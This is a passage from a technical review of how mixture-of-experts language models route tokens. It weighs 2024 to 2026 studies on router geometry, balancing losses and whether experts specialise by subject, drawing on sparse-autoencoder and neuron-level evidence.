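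*Statistical Advantages of Perturbing Cosine Router in Mixture of Experts* (2024) found that, in theory, the error in estimating the experts behind a cosine router can shrink as slowly as $1/\log^{\tau} n$ with $n$ examples, where $\tau$ is some positive constant (not the temperature here). If $\tau$ is 1, going from a million examples to a trillion only halves that bound. Adding noise to the vector lengths in the router's denominator makes the error shrink much faster.

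The original argument also depends on having far fewer experts than token dimensions. *MoRE* (2026) points out that this condition holds for a model with 64 experts and 4,096 dimensions but not for designs with very many small experts. Its own router also projects tokens to a lower dimension, but to save computation.

Do, Pham and colleagues use "collapse" in its later sense, to mean that experts converge on similar outputs. They credit Chi and colleagues with discovering this convergence, but Chi and colleagues' 2022 derivation does not show it.

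### Similar tokens reach similar experts

Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, argue that specialisation comes from how the model represents text, not from the router. In most sparse models, the router scores experts by multiplying the token vector by a matrix $P$. The scores of two tokens $h$ and $h'$ therefore differ by $P(h - h')$, which must be small if the vectors are close. Their bound on this difference is tighter because it mainly counts the directions in which real token vectors vary.

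The paper checked the bound on five pretrained models. Tokens with similar vectors always received similar scores, but tokens with very different vectors sometimes did too. Similar vectors are sufficient for similar routing but not necessary, although the paper's abstract claims both. The same pattern held for whole passages. The vectors of mathematical texts and general web pages were less similar to each other than those of passages from the same source, which explains why the two kinds of text tend to use different experts.

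The argument shows where routing patterns come from, but it does not rule out specialisation, because experts behind a linear router could still compute very different functions. The router also influences the representation, since the gate's gradient helps shape the token vectors during training.

*Routers Learn the Geometry of Their Experts* (Ahrac, Hochwald and Geva, 2026) describes how the router and the experts develop together. When a token with vector $x$ goes to expert $i$, the gradients on that expert's routing vector and on each row of its input matrices are multiples of $x$. An expert outside the top k gets no gradient from that token. Over training, each routing vector and the input rows of its expert therefore add up the same token vectors, with different coefficients.

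This coupling appears in trained models. In OLMoE, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3-30B-A3B, experts that the router scored higher for a token also responded more strongly to it in their first layers. Ahrac and colleagues then removed the component along the routing vector from the input of each selected expert in OLMoE, without changing the choice of experts or their weights. In 15 of 16 layers, this raised the loss 1.6 to 54 times as much as removing other directions that the same experts use. The direction that selects an expert thus carries information that the expert needs.

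They also trained four versions of a model with 1 billion parameters, 64 experts per layer and 6 active per token. The last version had no learned router. It kept a running average of the token vectors sent to each expert and routed each new token to the experts with the nearest averages.

| Router | Training perplexity | Excess load on the busiest expert (MaxVio) | Cosine between routing vectors, three layers |
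| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Learned, with balancing loss and z-loss | 15.09 | 0.526 | 0.63, 0.63, 0.57 |
| Learned, with balancing biases only | 15.01 | 0.084 | 0.32, 0.18, 0.13 |
| Learned, with balancing biases and a balancing loss within each sequence | 15.03 | 0.102 | |
| Running averages, with balancing biases | 15.40 | 0.037 | |

The router without learned weights came within 2.6% of the best perplexity. Much of what a router learns is therefore a summary of the tokens its experts have already processed. This result comes from one configuration at a small scale.

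Ahrac and colleagues conclude from the last column that the balancing loss makes the routing vectors alike and so erodes specialisation. The first part of this is uncertain because the same run also used a z-loss. Under plain gradient descent, the balancing loss changes the 64 routing vectors by amounts that add up to zero for each token, so it cannot give them a shared component. The z-loss pushes all of them in the same direction. (Their optimiser, AdamW, can upset the first cancellation, so the experiment does not separate the two causes.)

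Similar routing vectors need not weaken routing either. The vectors (3, 1) and (3, −1) have a cosine of 0.8, while (0, 1) and (0, −1) have a cosine of −1. The two pairs still produce the same softmax weights for every token, because the shared component in the first pair adds the same amount to both scores. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick prove a closely related result, that a simplified balancing loss pushes the router to give all experts the same score along any direction that the tokens share. The near-equal perplexities in the table also suggest that the extra similarity did little harm.

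### Experts that cover many unrelated subjects

If experts specialised by subject, a model should use different experts for different subjects. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Illusion of Specialization* using MMLU, a set of exam questions from many fields. In three models, a small group of experts, which they call a standing committee, received most of the routing weight regardless of subject. They think these experts handle syntax and the structure of reasoning while less-used experts supply subject knowledge, which would still be a division of labour, though an uneven one.

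Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick found little match between routing and content at a finer scale. They compared the experts that handled 80% of the tokens in each of 60 models' solutions to 30 competition mathematics problems. Two models' solutions to the same problem shared about 60% of these experts, which was no higher than the overlap between one model's solutions to different problems. However, all the texts were mathematical reasoning, so the result is little evidence of whether different subjects, such as mathematics and law, would use different experts.

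Their other experiment shows that the effect of removing experts depends heavily on the text used to measure it. In the last two layers of gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, they kept only the 12 of 32 experts used most on a single handwritten paragraph. The loss on prompts rose by less than 10%. When the text also included answers, the loss rose much more, so experts that looked dispensable on prompts were needed for the answers.

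*RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) proposes the superposed specialisation hypothesis, that each expert specialises in a collection of narrow, mostly unrelated subjects. Text contains far more narrow subjects than a layer has experts, so the subjects must be divided among them. Combining unrelated subjects in one expert could reduce interference, because they rarely occur together. A balancing loss on small batches could also produce such combinations, since it forces the router to spread one document's tokens over many experts.

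Lasy and colleagues tested the idea with sparse autoencoders, networks trained to rewrite a layer's vectors as combinations of a few directions from a large learned set. Each direction, or feature, tends to respond to a recognisable pattern in the text. For each expert, they selected the 20 features that best predicted when the router would choose it. They then grouped the features' descriptions into about 50 clusters by meaning.

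An expert with a single subject would have all 20 of its features in one cluster. On average, an expert's features were spread over 11.3 clusters in gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in OLMoE. Assigning features at random to 50 clusters of equal size would give an average of 16.6. Experts are far from having one subject, but they are more coherent than chance on this measure. How much more is uncertain, because clusters of unequal size would lower the random figure.

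Lasy and colleagues also had a language model describe each expert from such features, and another model predict from that description whether the router had chosen the expert in new passages. The table gives F1 scores, which account for both missed cases and false alarms and reach 1 for perfect prediction.

| Basis of the description | gpt-oss-20b | OLMoE |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Features | 0.49 | 0.60 |
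| Passages where the expert's output is largest | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| Its most frequent tokens, without a written description | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Always predicting "chosen" | 0.26 | 0.26 |

The features give the best descriptions, some of which combine topics as different as C++ preprocessor directives and herbs and spices. But a score of 0.49 leaves much of the routing unexplained. The method also describes only which tokens reach an expert, not what the expert does with them. Lasy and colleagues leave open the possibility that tokens with unrelated meanings share an expert because they need similar processing.

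### Distinct functions without human topics

The second row of that table uses a method from *The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Wermter and Lee, 2026), which reached a more favourable conclusion. It describes experts as specialists in narrow tasks, such as closing brackets in LaTeX, rather than in broad fields or particular words. Most of its descriptions scored above 0.8, but the test used equal numbers of positive and negative examples, so always answering "yes" would score 0.67. Under the stricter test of Lasy and colleagues, 19% of the method's descriptions for OLMoE scored exactly zero.

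Herbst and colleagues also wrote prompts to trigger particular OLMoE experts and ranked all experts in the layer by how much they promoted an expected word. The targeted expert was usually among the top eight. Since OLMoE runs eight experts per token, this shows little more than that the router chose it. The control is more informative, because on 80% of prompts written for other experts, the router did not choose the targeted expert.

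They also grouped the model's vocabulary into 10 to 5,000 clusters and measured how far the words that each expert promotes differ from the layer's average. In late layers, the difference was largest with 5,000 clusters, which they take as evidence of fine-grained specialisation. But part of the increase is arithmetic, because splitting categories more finely can never reduce this kind of difference.

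The best evidence that sparse experts compute different functions comes from *SAE Interprets MoE* by Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026). They trained sparse autoencoders on the combined expert output of three layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B, which runs 8 of 128 experts per token. This output is a weighted sum of the experts' outputs, so each feature's activation splits exactly into contributions from the eight experts, plus a constant.

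In layer 30, the three largest gate weights averaged 0.231, 0.169 and 0.137. The three largest expert shares of a feature's activation averaged 0.512, 0.185 and 0.115. If the eight experts had returned the same vector, each expert's share would have equalled its gate weight. The shares were much more uneven than the gate weights, which shows that experts active on the same token return different vectors.

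The same experts also tend to drive a given feature throughout the text. Zhuo and colleagues called an expert dominant for a feature if it supplied at least 20% of the feature's average activation. In each layer, 85% to 93% of the features had one or two dominant experts. Many of these experts had recognisable themes in layer 30. For expert 50, 86.7% of the features concerned Java development, compared with 1.9% in a random sample from the other experts.

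They also stress that the experts' sets of features hardly overlap, but this mostly follows from their finding that each feature has few experts. If the features were assigned at random, two average experts would share only about 0.2% of their features, and the measured figure for layer 30 was 0.16%. Some of the themes are also incoherent. One expert was labelled "coding algorithms and musculoskeletal fitness", the kind of combination that Lasy and colleagues predict. The two studies also differ because one describes the features that lead to an expert and the other describes the features that the expert produces. Qwen3-30B-A3B has four times as many experts per layer as gpt-oss-20b, so each expert has fewer subjects to cover.

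Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, looked for specialisation inside the experts. They ranked neurons in six models by their contribution to a layer's output on chat, mathematics, medicine, Chinese text and code, and kept the top 6.25%. Two samples from the same domain shared 58% to 74% of these neurons, compared with 15% to 24% for samples from different domains. Neurons important for only one domain were concentrated in some experts, which the router also favoured for that domain, but those experts also held neurons important for other domains. A model's neurons can therefore be clearly specialised even when its experts look mixed as wholes.

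### What carries over to soft routing

Top-k models still average the outputs of the experts they select. Qwen3-30B-A3B selects eight experts for each token and blends them fairly evenly. Three of them have gate weights of 0.231, 0.169 and 0.137, where an equal share would be 0.125. The model learns through this blended output, but its experts still return very different vectors for the same token, so averaging alone does not force experts to become alike. This agrees with the earlier analysis of the blended loss.

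This does not show that each expert would work alone, because co-adaptation also produces experts that contribute differently to the same output. Zhuo and colleagues counted only positive contributions to each feature, although on average between one and two of the eight experts contributed negatively. Testing for co-adaptation would require running the experts in isolation, as described earlier.

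The coupling that Ahrac and colleagues describe is weaker under soft routing because no expert is excluded. Each token changes every expert in proportion to that expert's gate weight, so the experts' training histories differ only to the extent that the gate's weights vary between inputs. If the weights are nearly uniform, all the experts are trained on nearly the same mix of tokens. A gate that puts 0.97 of its weight on one expert is much closer to the sparse case.

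The pull that Chi and colleagues found arises only when experts already differ. If all the outputs $u_i$ are equal, the terms in the formula add up to zero, whatever the gate's weights. Hidden-state collapse therefore cannot explain why identical soft-routed experts stay identical, though, as noted earlier, it can slow their separation.

Herbst and colleagues found that concepts were easier to read from single neurons when a model ran a smaller share of its experts. They were harder to read in Mixtral, which runs 2 of its 8 experts (25%), than in models that run about 6%. Soft routing runs every expert, so if the trend continued, its experts would be the least specialised by this measure. That is a long extrapolation, and the models compared also differ in size and training data.

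The bound of Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick applies directly to soft routing, since a soft gate with linear scores also gives similar weights to similar tokens. The counting argument of Lasy and colleagues applies even more strongly, because many soft-routed mixtures have only 2 to 8 experts, so each expert has to cover many kinds of input. Experts that divide the work usefully could therefore appear unspecialised when their gate weights are compared with topic labels.
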